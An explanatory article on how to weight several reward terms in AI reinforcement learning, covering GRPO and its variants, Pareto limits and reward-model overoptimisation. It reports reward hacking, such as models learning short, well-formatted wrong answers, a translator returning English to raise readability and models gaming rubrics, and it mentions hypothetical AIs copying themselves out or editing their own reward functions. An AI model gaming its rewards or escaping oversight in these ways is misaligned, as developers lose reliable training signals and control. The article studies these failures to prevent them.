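# Setting the weights of several reward terms in AI training without catastrophic trial and error

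## Reward terms, their weights and why errors in them matter

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a chess program, the situation is the board position and the action is a move. In a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the situation is what the user wrote and the action is the reply.

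A chess program can be trained with a single score for winning, but most systems need more than one because their designers want several things at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes the better-rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written guidelines for the model, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the trained model's behaviour depends on which signals are used and their relative weights.

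### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine several scores is to multiply each by a number and add up the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is a reward term that scores one thing. Each w is that term's weight, and R is the total that training increases.

An assistant might be trained with three reward terms, for solving the problem, pleasing the user and avoiding harm, each scored from 0 to 1. A user wants to lose ten kilos in the month before a wedding and asks for a meal plan. The assistant could be frank, explaining that this is too fast and offering a slower plan. It could flatter the user, supplying a crash diet with warm praise for their determination. Or it could refuse and tell the user to see a doctor. The scores here are illustrative.

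| Answer | Solves problem | Pleases user | Avoids harm | Total at 1:1:1 | Total at 1:2:1 | Total at 1:1:12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **2.1** | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | **3.0** | 7.5 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | **12.1** |

With equal weights, the frank answer wins narrowly. The flattering answer moves ahead once the weight on pleasing the user passes about 1.17, and doubling the original weight makes it win by half a point, although the answers and their scores have not changed. If the weight on avoiding harm is very large, such as 12, the refusal wins because it gives no advice that could be bad, and training would push the assistant towards being useless.

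With the other two weights at 1, the frank answer wins for any harm weight between 0.75 and 11. A weight's acceptable range is the interval within which the resulting behaviour is good enough. The harm weight's range is wide, but the weight on pleasing can rise only 17 per cent from its starting value before the frank answer stops winning. These ranges hold for one request about one diet. A question about painkillers or a broken spreadsheet would have different scores and so different ranges, but the assistant uses a single set of weights for all of them.

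Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling all three weights from 1:1:1 gives totals of 4.2, 4.0 and 2.2, in the same order as before. In general, multiplying every weight by the same positive number c turns every total R into cR, so the answer with the highest total stays the same. Designers can therefore fix one weight at 1 and set the rest relative to it, which leaves k − 1 free choices for k terms. The diet assistant has two free choices, and a system with ten terms has nine. Researchers often write weights as ratios. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, compares 1:1:1 with 3:1:1. The term with triple weight came out worse than it did under equal weights. The cause must lie in the course of training, because the arithmetic of a sum can't explain this result.

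Sums like this are common. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes balancing several objectives as the default for general-purpose language models, and notes that it requires manually tuned weights. One of its examples is the model Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward with its own weight. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) defines the reward for a model that solves math problems as a weighted sum of correctness, length and formatting, with nonnegative weights.

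Mistral, a French AI company, published its reward weights in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers). A reply gets 0.1 for using the required format, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and 0.1 for keeping to one language throughout. It loses up to 0.1 if it runs close to the length limit. A correct answer that mixes languages and runs too long therefore still scores 0.9, while a wrong answer that meets every other requirement scores 0.2. The small terms can't raise a wrong answer's score above a correct one's, and they mostly decide between answers that are equally correct. Giving only 0.1 for consistent language, and translating a tenth of the English problems into other languages, was enough to keep language mixing very low.

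In Mistral's scheme, a reply that breaks the format gets zero and no further grading, however good its mathematics is. A plain weighted sum instead lets a gain on one term offset a loss on another. With weights of 1:2:1, the diet assistant can make up for losing a whole point on avoiding harm by gaining half a point on pleasing the user.

The overall size of the weights can matter as well as their ratios, because some training methods subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. If the rewards are not rescaled, doubling every weight halves the relative force of that penalty, so the penalty acts like another term with its own weight. Mistral dropped the penalty. Its method also takes the difference between each reply's reward and the average for the same prompt, then divides these differences by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.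 Doubling every weight doubles both the differences and their standard deviation, so the result stays the same.

### Choosing, measuring and weighting

Whoever writes a reward function has to decide which terms to include, how to measure each one, and how much weight to give it. Problems blamed on the weights often come from the first two decisions. The designers of the diet assistant would make the first kind of mistake if they forgot to include harm, and the second if they measured it by counting complaints, which misses every user who comes to harm and never writes in. They would make a weighting mistake if they measured harm well but set its weight at 0.5, in which case the flattering answer would win by 1.75 to 1.65.

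The distinction matters because changing the weights fixes only errors in the weights. Leaving a term out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, but a search over weights can't find a term that nobody wrote down. Changing the weight of a poor measure doesn't make it a better measure either. The complaint count, for example, is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and giving it more weight makes the assistant better at avoiding complaints but not necessarily at meeting the designers' actual goal.

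Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested such errors in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote down a "true" reward, trained systems on flawed versions of it, and checked whether the true reward fell as they made the systems more capable, mainly by enlarging the neural networks. In the traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes with little acceleration. Putting too little weight on acceleration did no damage, but replacing commute time with average speed did. Larger networks learned to stop cars on the ramp from merging, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, but left the cars on the ramp stuck. In the COVID simulation, the flawed reward left out political cost, and a larger network imposed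 restrictions early, when the public could still see few signs of illness.

Across nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell in five cases. Four of the nine were wrong only in their weights, and the true reward fell in one of those four, compared with four of the other five. This suggests that wrong weights may be the mildest kind of mistake, though nine cases are few and the outcome depends on how far off the researchers set the weights. One of the apparently harmless cases also turned bad on a different test. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and the true reward moved together at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. This is called overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that its score rises while the intended result gets worse. A wrong weight can therefore seem harmless early in training and do damage later.

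### Drives as reward terms

People and animals have something like reward terms too. Hunger, pain and sympathy are drives, inborn sources of reward or displeasure that influence what a creature learns to do. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3: Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, starts out producing nothing useful and learns over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends out the reward signals from which the rest learns. Byrnes argues that the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and humans, and that squirrels end up burying nuts while humans pursue status because their brainstems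 reward different things.

In this picture, a drive is a term in the brain's reward function, and the drive's strength corresponds to the term's weight. Under the influence of their drives, people learn goals such as getting out of debt, but those goals aren't drives themselves.

Adam Marblestone, who had proposed a related idea in 2016, reviews the evidence in the magazine Asterisk and calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In its favour, he cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions hold many specific inborn instructions. He also mentions that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's learning centre. This supports the idea of many separate teaching signals, but it fits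 less well with the idea that everything is summed into one number.

Measurement is a problem for brains as well. The hypothalamus has no concept of a respected colleague, yet people feel shame when they blunder in front of one. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses how inborn circuits can respond to ideas that the other part of the brain has learned.

His practical interest is in a hypothetical AI that would learn by the same kind of algorithm as the brain. Its source code would have a slot for the reward function, and programmers could put anything there, including drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. He expects that drive would work for a while and then fail catastrophically once the AI became able to hack into the bank's website. In *Reward Function Design* he calls for a field of research on what to put in that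 slot, with human social instincts as a case worth studying. He doesn't want anyone to copy those instincts wholesale. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he points out that they include bloodlust and status-seeking, and that even sympathy would need a strength between negligible and overwhelming.

No such AI exists yet. Developers first train today's language models to predict large amounts of text, so reinforcement learning starts from a model that is already very capable. Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory is of little use to AI safety. Developers have to set weights either way, because they already train language models on several reward signals at once. The dispute only affects how much they can learn about setting those weights from studying human drives.

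### Errors that nobody can undo

Most errors in weights are recoverable. Developers notice a problem and return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. A catastrophic error is one that nobody can correct afterwards, so anything learned from it comes too late to use.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable error, such as a self-driving car's crash, which the car can't make up for by driving well later. This sense is somewhat wider than the one that applies when there is no next attempt, because the people in the car may not recover but the manufacturer can still change the next car. Byrnes gives two candidates for the stricter sense in *Reward Function Design*: an AI's plan to smuggle out a copy of itself and a plan to edit its own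 reward function. The reward function can respond to such a plan only after the AI has carried it out, when a low score is too late to make a difference.

Most learning theory leaves these cases out. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that trial-and-error methods work only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible, for example because someone resets the system after every attempt. The usual standard of success is that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero over time, which can happen even if one step is a disaster. Suppose a system has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Its average looks excellent, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, because the chances multiply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore judge a system by the product of its chances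 of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

The 2025 paper reduces the problem to a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system cannot tell from experience which is which, and it cannot undo its choice after trying one. One response is to experiment only in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general system will meet situations in use that it never met in the laboratory. This difference is called distribution shift, and AI systems often behave unpredictably under it.

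The remedy in both papers is a mentor, such as a backup driver, whom the system can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. But a mentor demonstrates actions, while the people who set reward weights have to judge the whole policy that each set of weights produces. They usually tune the weights by trial and error, training a policy, looking for failures in its behavior, and adjusting the weights before training again. Much of their information about the weights comes from those failures. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they need another source of information, and it is an open question what that source could be and how far they could trust it.

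## What a weight does during training

The weighted sum determines which answer scores best, but training methods often learn from comparisons between answers, which can give a term far more or far less influence than its weight suggests. A term's effective weight is its actual influence on learning, which depends on both its assigned weight and how much its score varies.

The difference is easy to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Mistral used a variant of it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between four and sixteen. Each answer receives a total reward R, the weighted sum of its terms, and GRPO turns R into a number called the advantage:

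A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero produces a stronger update.

Only score differences among the answers sampled for a prompt count, so a term that gives them all the same score has no effect. For example, a harm term with a weight of 1,000 does nothing on a prompt if none of the sampled answers is harmful.

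### How variation changes a term's influence

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question. Two are correct and two are wrong, and in each pair one is polished and one is plain. Correctness scores 1 or 0, style scores 0.8 or 0.7, and both terms have a weight of 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Total | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately scaled terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.09 | +2 |
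| Correct, plain | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −2 |

Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and style has one of 0.05. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) simply add up once each is multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var(R) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² = 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525

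Correctness supplies about 99 per cent of the variance that drives learning (0.25 of 0.2525), although the weights are equal. Style would need a weight of 10 to match it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when terms are uncorrelated, a term's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Here that gives 0.995 for correctness and 0.1 for style. Such imbalances are easy to produce. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), a single reward accounts for about 91 per cent of the quantity that sets GRPO's scaling.

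Designers who think a correct answer is worth ten times as much as a polished one would be happy with the GRPO column. The result is a fault when the spread of a score comes from an arbitrary choice of scale. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually returned simplified English instead of Japanese. Across the test set, GRPO raised that model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The researchers trace the failure to the readability score, which varied more than the accuracy score. The readability measure was also flawed, since it gave the English text 0.99, but the large spread made the flaw worth exploiting. When they scaled both terms to the same spread, readability rose from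 0.67 to 0.69 and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.66.

Effective weights also change during training. A pass-or-fail term has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers pass and 0.14 when 98 per cent do. The term's influence therefore shrinks as the pass rate nears 100 per cent, even though its assigned weight stays the same.

Correlation between terms also changes how strongly each one moves with the total reward. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.3, each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Brevity's covariance with the total, a measure of how strongly the two move together, is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8. Accuracy's is 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. The weights are in a ratio of 1:0.3, but the covariances are in a ratio of roughly 1:0.7, because rewarding accuracy also rewards the brevity that tends to come with it.

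Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove this overlap mathematically and found that the correction can turn a weight negative. In one maths experiment, the rewards for accuracy and correct format had a correlation of about 0.98. The correction changed the accuracy weight from 1 to 2.94 and the format weight from 0.3 to −2.01. Training therefore penalised correct format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Olaleye and colleagues point out that correlation needs correcting only under some interpretations of a weight. If a weight is meant as the value of one raw point on a term, the plain sum is already right.

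### Scaling each term separately

GRPO's scaling also hides differences between prompts. Suppose a task has two pass-or-fail rewards and the model writes two answers. If one answer earns zero points, the advantages are the same whether the other earns one or two, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, introduces a method that scales each term separately to compute its advantage, multiplies that by the term's weight, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Before the rescaling, an answer that passes both tests gets twice the advantage of one that passes a single test. When the researchers trained a small model to use external software tools, GDPO brought average accuracy to 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 under GRPO, and format compliance to 80.7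 per cent, compared with 76.3.

The last column of the table shows the result of scaling correctness and style separately, without the final rescaling. The two terms now have equal influence, but a correct plain answer ties with a wrong polished one. Olaleye and colleagues show that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect multiplies each raw term by its weight divided by its standard deviation. That multiplier is 2 for correctness here and 20 for style, so a tenth of a point of style offsets the whole difference between right and wrong.

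Designers have to choose whether a weight fixes the value of a point on a reward term or the term's influence on training. A plain sum keeps the value of a point fixed, but the term's influence drifts. Scaling each term separately keeps its influence fixed on prompts where the term varies, but the value of a point then changes from prompt to prompt.

Equal influence also causes trouble once the model has mastered a term, as He, Bi and colleagues argue in *SAW* (2026). When nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies them. In their four-answer example, an answer 0.05 above or below average on the mastered term gets an advantage of 1.41 or −1.41. On another term, the one answer that succeeds gets 1.73 and the three that fail get −0.58 each. If the successful answer is 0.05 below average on the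 mastered term, its total is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. A failed answer that is 0.05 above average gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83 and ranks higher.

He and colleagues weight each term by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which shrinks as scores bunch together near the top. The gains over plain GDPO were modest. Overall tool-use accuracy rose from 33.82 to 34.02 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.58 to 36.62 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter one.

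Other researchers proposed rival rules in 2026, and some of them pull in opposite directions. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, start from the fact that a term affects a prompt only if the answers differ on it. If each answer passes a test with probability p, a group of G answers contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

When half of all answers pass a term, 88 per cent of groups of four contain both passes and failures, but when 98 per cent pass, only 8 per cent of groups do. Zheng and colleagues raise the weight of terms that are seldom active. Unless a cap applied, their basic rule would raise the weight of a term that 98 per cent of answers pass by a factor of about 3.4 relative to one that half pass.

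Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a term's weight as its average score nears the maximum. A simple version of their rule multiplies the weight by the share of the score range that the model has yet to achieve. The multiplier is 0.02 for a term with a 98 per cent pass rate and 0.5 for one with a 50 per cent pass rate, so the first term's weight relative to the second falls to a twenty-fifth of what it was.

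Both rules did well in their own tests. Zheng and colleagues reached high format compliance in up to 26 per cent fewer steps than GDPO, and Wang and colleagues beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons. Which rule is better depends on what kind of failure makes up the last 2 per cent. The remaining failures hardly matter if the term checks formatting, but they may matter more than everything else if it checks for dangerous advice, and a pass rate doesn't show which case applies. Wang and colleagues also caution that an unachieved part of the score range may not be achievable.

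Rare failures are hard to learn from under any of these rules. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the model writes 16 answers per prompt, the harm term affects only 1.6 per cent of prompts, and its weight makes no difference on the rest.

### When the total rises and the main term falls

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* how a weighted sum can lead to reward hacking even when every term is sound. Reward hacking usually means a model exploits a flaw in what the reward measures. In aggregation-induced reward hacking, the problem comes from adding the terms together.

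In one experiment, researchers trained models on maths problems with GRPO and three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2 as the model learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were mostly wrong.

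The best answer, one that was correct, neat and short, would still have earned the most. But a wrong answer that was neat and short scored 2, while a correct answer that was neither scored 1. Mistral's small weights on the minor terms prevent wrong answers from outscoring correct ones when both are in the required format.

Once short, wrong answers become common, the model has trouble recovering. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight answers. If every answer had the same chance of being correct, the share of groups with no correct answer would be 9 per cent at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47 per cent at 0.090. Accuracy can't distinguish between the answers in those groups, so its effective weight falls when the model most needs to improve on it.

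Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each term it computes three quantities:

- Shortfall, S, is larger when the term's average score is below the average for all the terms.
- Volatility, V, is larger when the score varies a lot relative to its mean.
- Progress, P, is larger when the score has stalled or fallen.

With K terms, the new weight of term i is

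wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / (S₁V₁P₁ + … + SₖVₖPₖ)

The weights always average 1, and a term's weight rises most when the term is behind, unstable and stuck all at once. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over three maths benchmarks. DRBO-delta is an earlier adaptive method that gives more weight to terms that have recently improved, roughly the opposite of AMRP's progress rule.

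| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has the best accuracy, but fixed weights score higher on the plain average of accuracy, format and length, and DRBO-delta scores higher than both. If format and length share the rest of the overall score equally, AMRP beats fixed weights only when accuracy counts for more than about 51 per cent, and beats DRBO-delta only when it counts for more than about 73 per cent.

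That assumption is reasonable for a maths model. Training with fixed weights left this one worse at maths than before, which few people would accept in exchange for tidier answers. But it is still a judgement about what matters, and it isn't built into AMRP's formula, which gives more weight to any term with a low score. Yuan and colleagues also tested a preference for accuracy, at 1.5:0.75:0.75. That ratio gave an accuracy of 45.9 when used as fixed weights, still below the untrained model, and 60.2 when used as a standing preference inside AMRP, about the same as AMRP without it. Here, adapting the weights during training mattered more than the starting ratio.

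The results varied with the model and the task. With another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP beat fixed weights on the plain average as well, by 71.0 to 70.5. On open-ended questions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, AMRP beat fixed weights by less than a point.

### When changing a weight does not steer

Raising or lowering a reward's weight doesn't always have much effect on the behaviour it rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with one reward for correctness and one for keeping to the limit. Keeping to the limit was much easier. When they lowered its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition maths test, shifted by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

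Changing the form of the reward had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the number of overlong answers, as one would expect. The weight became a usable control only after wrong answers could no longer earn the length reward.

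*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, published in July 2026, describes a more puzzling failure. The study trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, and scored each diagram on how well it followed the diagram rules, how easy it was to read and how well it matched the description. After fine-tuning each model on example diagrams, the researchers compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weights that favoured each score in turn.

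For Llama 3.1 8B, every attempt to favour a score lowered that score. Tripling the weight on diagram rules lowered the rule score from 0.926 to 0.662. Readability fell from 0.934 to 0.813 when it was favoured, and the score for a faithful match fell from 0.594 to 0.564. In the last case, only 38 of the 105 test outputs were valid diagrams, compared with 102 under equal weights.

Changing the reward weights only partly worked as intended for Qwen 2.5 14B. Favouring readability raised the readability score from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered the rule score from 0.888 to 0.812. Favouring diagram rules did not significantly change the rule score, and favouring a faithful match slightly reduced the match score.

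The researchers suggest that the heavily weighted score dominated each comparison even though the candidates differed little on it, so the training signal was mostly noise. That would fit with GRPO, which also compares answers within a group, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

Equal weights may not be best in general. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and trained the original Llama model, weights that favoured a faithful match beat equal weights on all three scores. They also trained Llama twice with mathematically identical equal weights, using separate software for each run, and the rule scores differed by 0.059. The fall of 0.264 under rule-heavy weights is much larger than that, but many of the smaller differences are not. Each model produced only one output per test description, so a designer could easily credit the weights with an effect that came from chance.

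### What no set of weights can select

Better scaling can't solve every problem, because a weighted sum can never select some policies. Suppose training could produce three assistants, scored on usefulness and caution. The bold assistant scores (1, 0), the timid one (0, 1) and the balanced one (0.45, 0.45). With a weight of w on usefulness and 1 − w on caution, the totals are:

- bold: w
- timid: 1 − w
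- balanced: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced assistant never wins. Near equal weights, a tiny adjustment also swaps one extreme for the other, since the bold assistant wins at w = 0.51 and the timid one wins at w = 0.49.

If the balanced assistant scored 0.55 on both, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55, and a thorough search would find such a weight. With a score of 0.45 on both, no value of w makes it win. Rescaling a term by a constant doesn't help either, because that only changes its weight.

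*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a general limit of weighted sums. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one reward term without doing worse on another. Where the front curves inwards, no choice of weights gives the policies there the highest total, even if they are the ones people want.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that turning several scores into one number always loses information. At equal weights, the bold and timid assistants have the same total, so the designers can't tell from the total which one they have. Yuan and colleagues could see accuracy collapsing only because they recorded each term separately. Losing this information also makes it harder to change priorities later. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on one total for travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If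 fuel becomes expensive, its developers have to rewrite the reward and train again, whereas a system that had learned about each factor separately could switch to another policy at once.

Choosing between the bold and timid assistants by coin flip before each conversation gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced assistant's 0.45 on both counts. One might therefore argue that nobody needs the balanced assistant.

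Whether that is good enough depends on if the designers wanted an average. A delivery company that pays one fuel bill for all its vans can run half of them for speed and half for economy, because only the totals matter. But someone who asks an assistant about a drug dose gets one answer. Under the coin flip, half the users get useful but reckless advice and the other half get cautious but useless advice. If an acceptable answer needs at least 0.4 on both terms, only the balanced assistant's answers are acceptable. If a zero on caution means a catastrophic error, good scores in other conversations can't make up for it.

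Designers who want an even mix of the bold and timid assistants can't get it by adjusting weights. At equal weights, both assistants and every mixture of them have the same total of 0.5, so the reward doesn't favour an even mix. The designers would have to mix the two policies deliberately. To get the balanced assistant, they would have to change the form of the reward or set a minimum for each term.

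## When too little and too much are both harmful

A designer who can't calculate the right weight may still expect to find it between a value that is clearly too low and one that is clearly too high. This assumes an inverted-U curve, in which results improve as a quantity rises to some level and worsen beyond it. Inverted-U curves appear in research on food, drugs, personality and AI training, but the quantity being varied differs.

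| Curve | What increases | What rises and then falls |
|---|---|---|
| Amount curve | The amount of a good thing, such as food eaten | The benefit of having it |
| Weight curve | The weight on a reward term | The quality of the behaviour that training produces |
| Optimisation curve | How hard training pushes up a proxy | The result the designers wanted |

Evidence for one of these curves is not evidence for another. Suppose an animal's reward for eating f portions of food is 2f − f², which peaks at one portion, and finding each portion costs 1 point of effort. With a weight of w on eating, the total is

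R = w(2f − f²) − f

For any w above 0.5, the total is highest at f = 1 − 1/(2w). The animal eats 0.5 of a portion when w is 1, 0.9 when w is 5 and 0.99 when w is 50. It never eats more than one portion, however large the weight, because the term stops rewarding food at that point. A term with a built-in best level is called a homeostatic reward. If the term counted portions instead, the total would be wf − f, and the animal would eat nothing when w was below 1 and everything it could find when w was above 1. Overeating is equally bad for the animal under either term, but a large weight causes it only when the term counts portions.

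A reward term's weight can be too low or too high even when more of what it rewards would never be harmful. More correct answers are always better, for example, but a large enough weight on correctness can ruin an assistant by leaving the harm term with no influence. A system with a single reward term has no relative weights to get wrong, but its designers can still overoptimise that term if it is a flawed proxy for what they want.

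### Pushing a proxy too far

In AI, the optimisation curve is the best measured of the three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in language models from the GPT-3 series. The proxies were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then raise the score that a small reward model gave to a language model's answers while tracking the score from the large one, the "gold" reward.

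They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. To compare the result with the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

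R(d) = d(α − βd) = αd − βd²

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain wears away. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

so the peak reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold reward is back to where it started.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

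Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The gain R peaks at the distance d where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. It is easier to go too far with reinforcement learning because each update starts from the model the last one produced, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help much in their experiments. Raising its weight worked like stopping early. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve, and the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model didn't improve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

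Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but choosing the highest is harmless because the proxy still ranks the answers correctly. Random noise needn't lower the true reward either. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy.

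Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

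Training can also over-optimize rubrics, the checklists that AI graders use to score answers. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

A more accurate grader may not prevent this if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to cover every item on the rubric while their answers became wordier, less relevant and less accurate. In the best case with a strong grader, judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the trained model to the original only 37.6 per cent of the time.

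The fall is not inevitable, however. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. That allows four shapes: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. A designer who sees the true reward drop at first therefore can't tell whether it will recover. Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm that finds the turning point, but it needs true scores as well as proxy scores. When a bad result would be catastrophic, designers can't safely collect true scores from beyond the peak.

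The position of the peak also depends on how much people have told the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, K the KL divergence, σ the spread in true quality between answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

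σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the useful limit on K from 7.1 to 13.3 and the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

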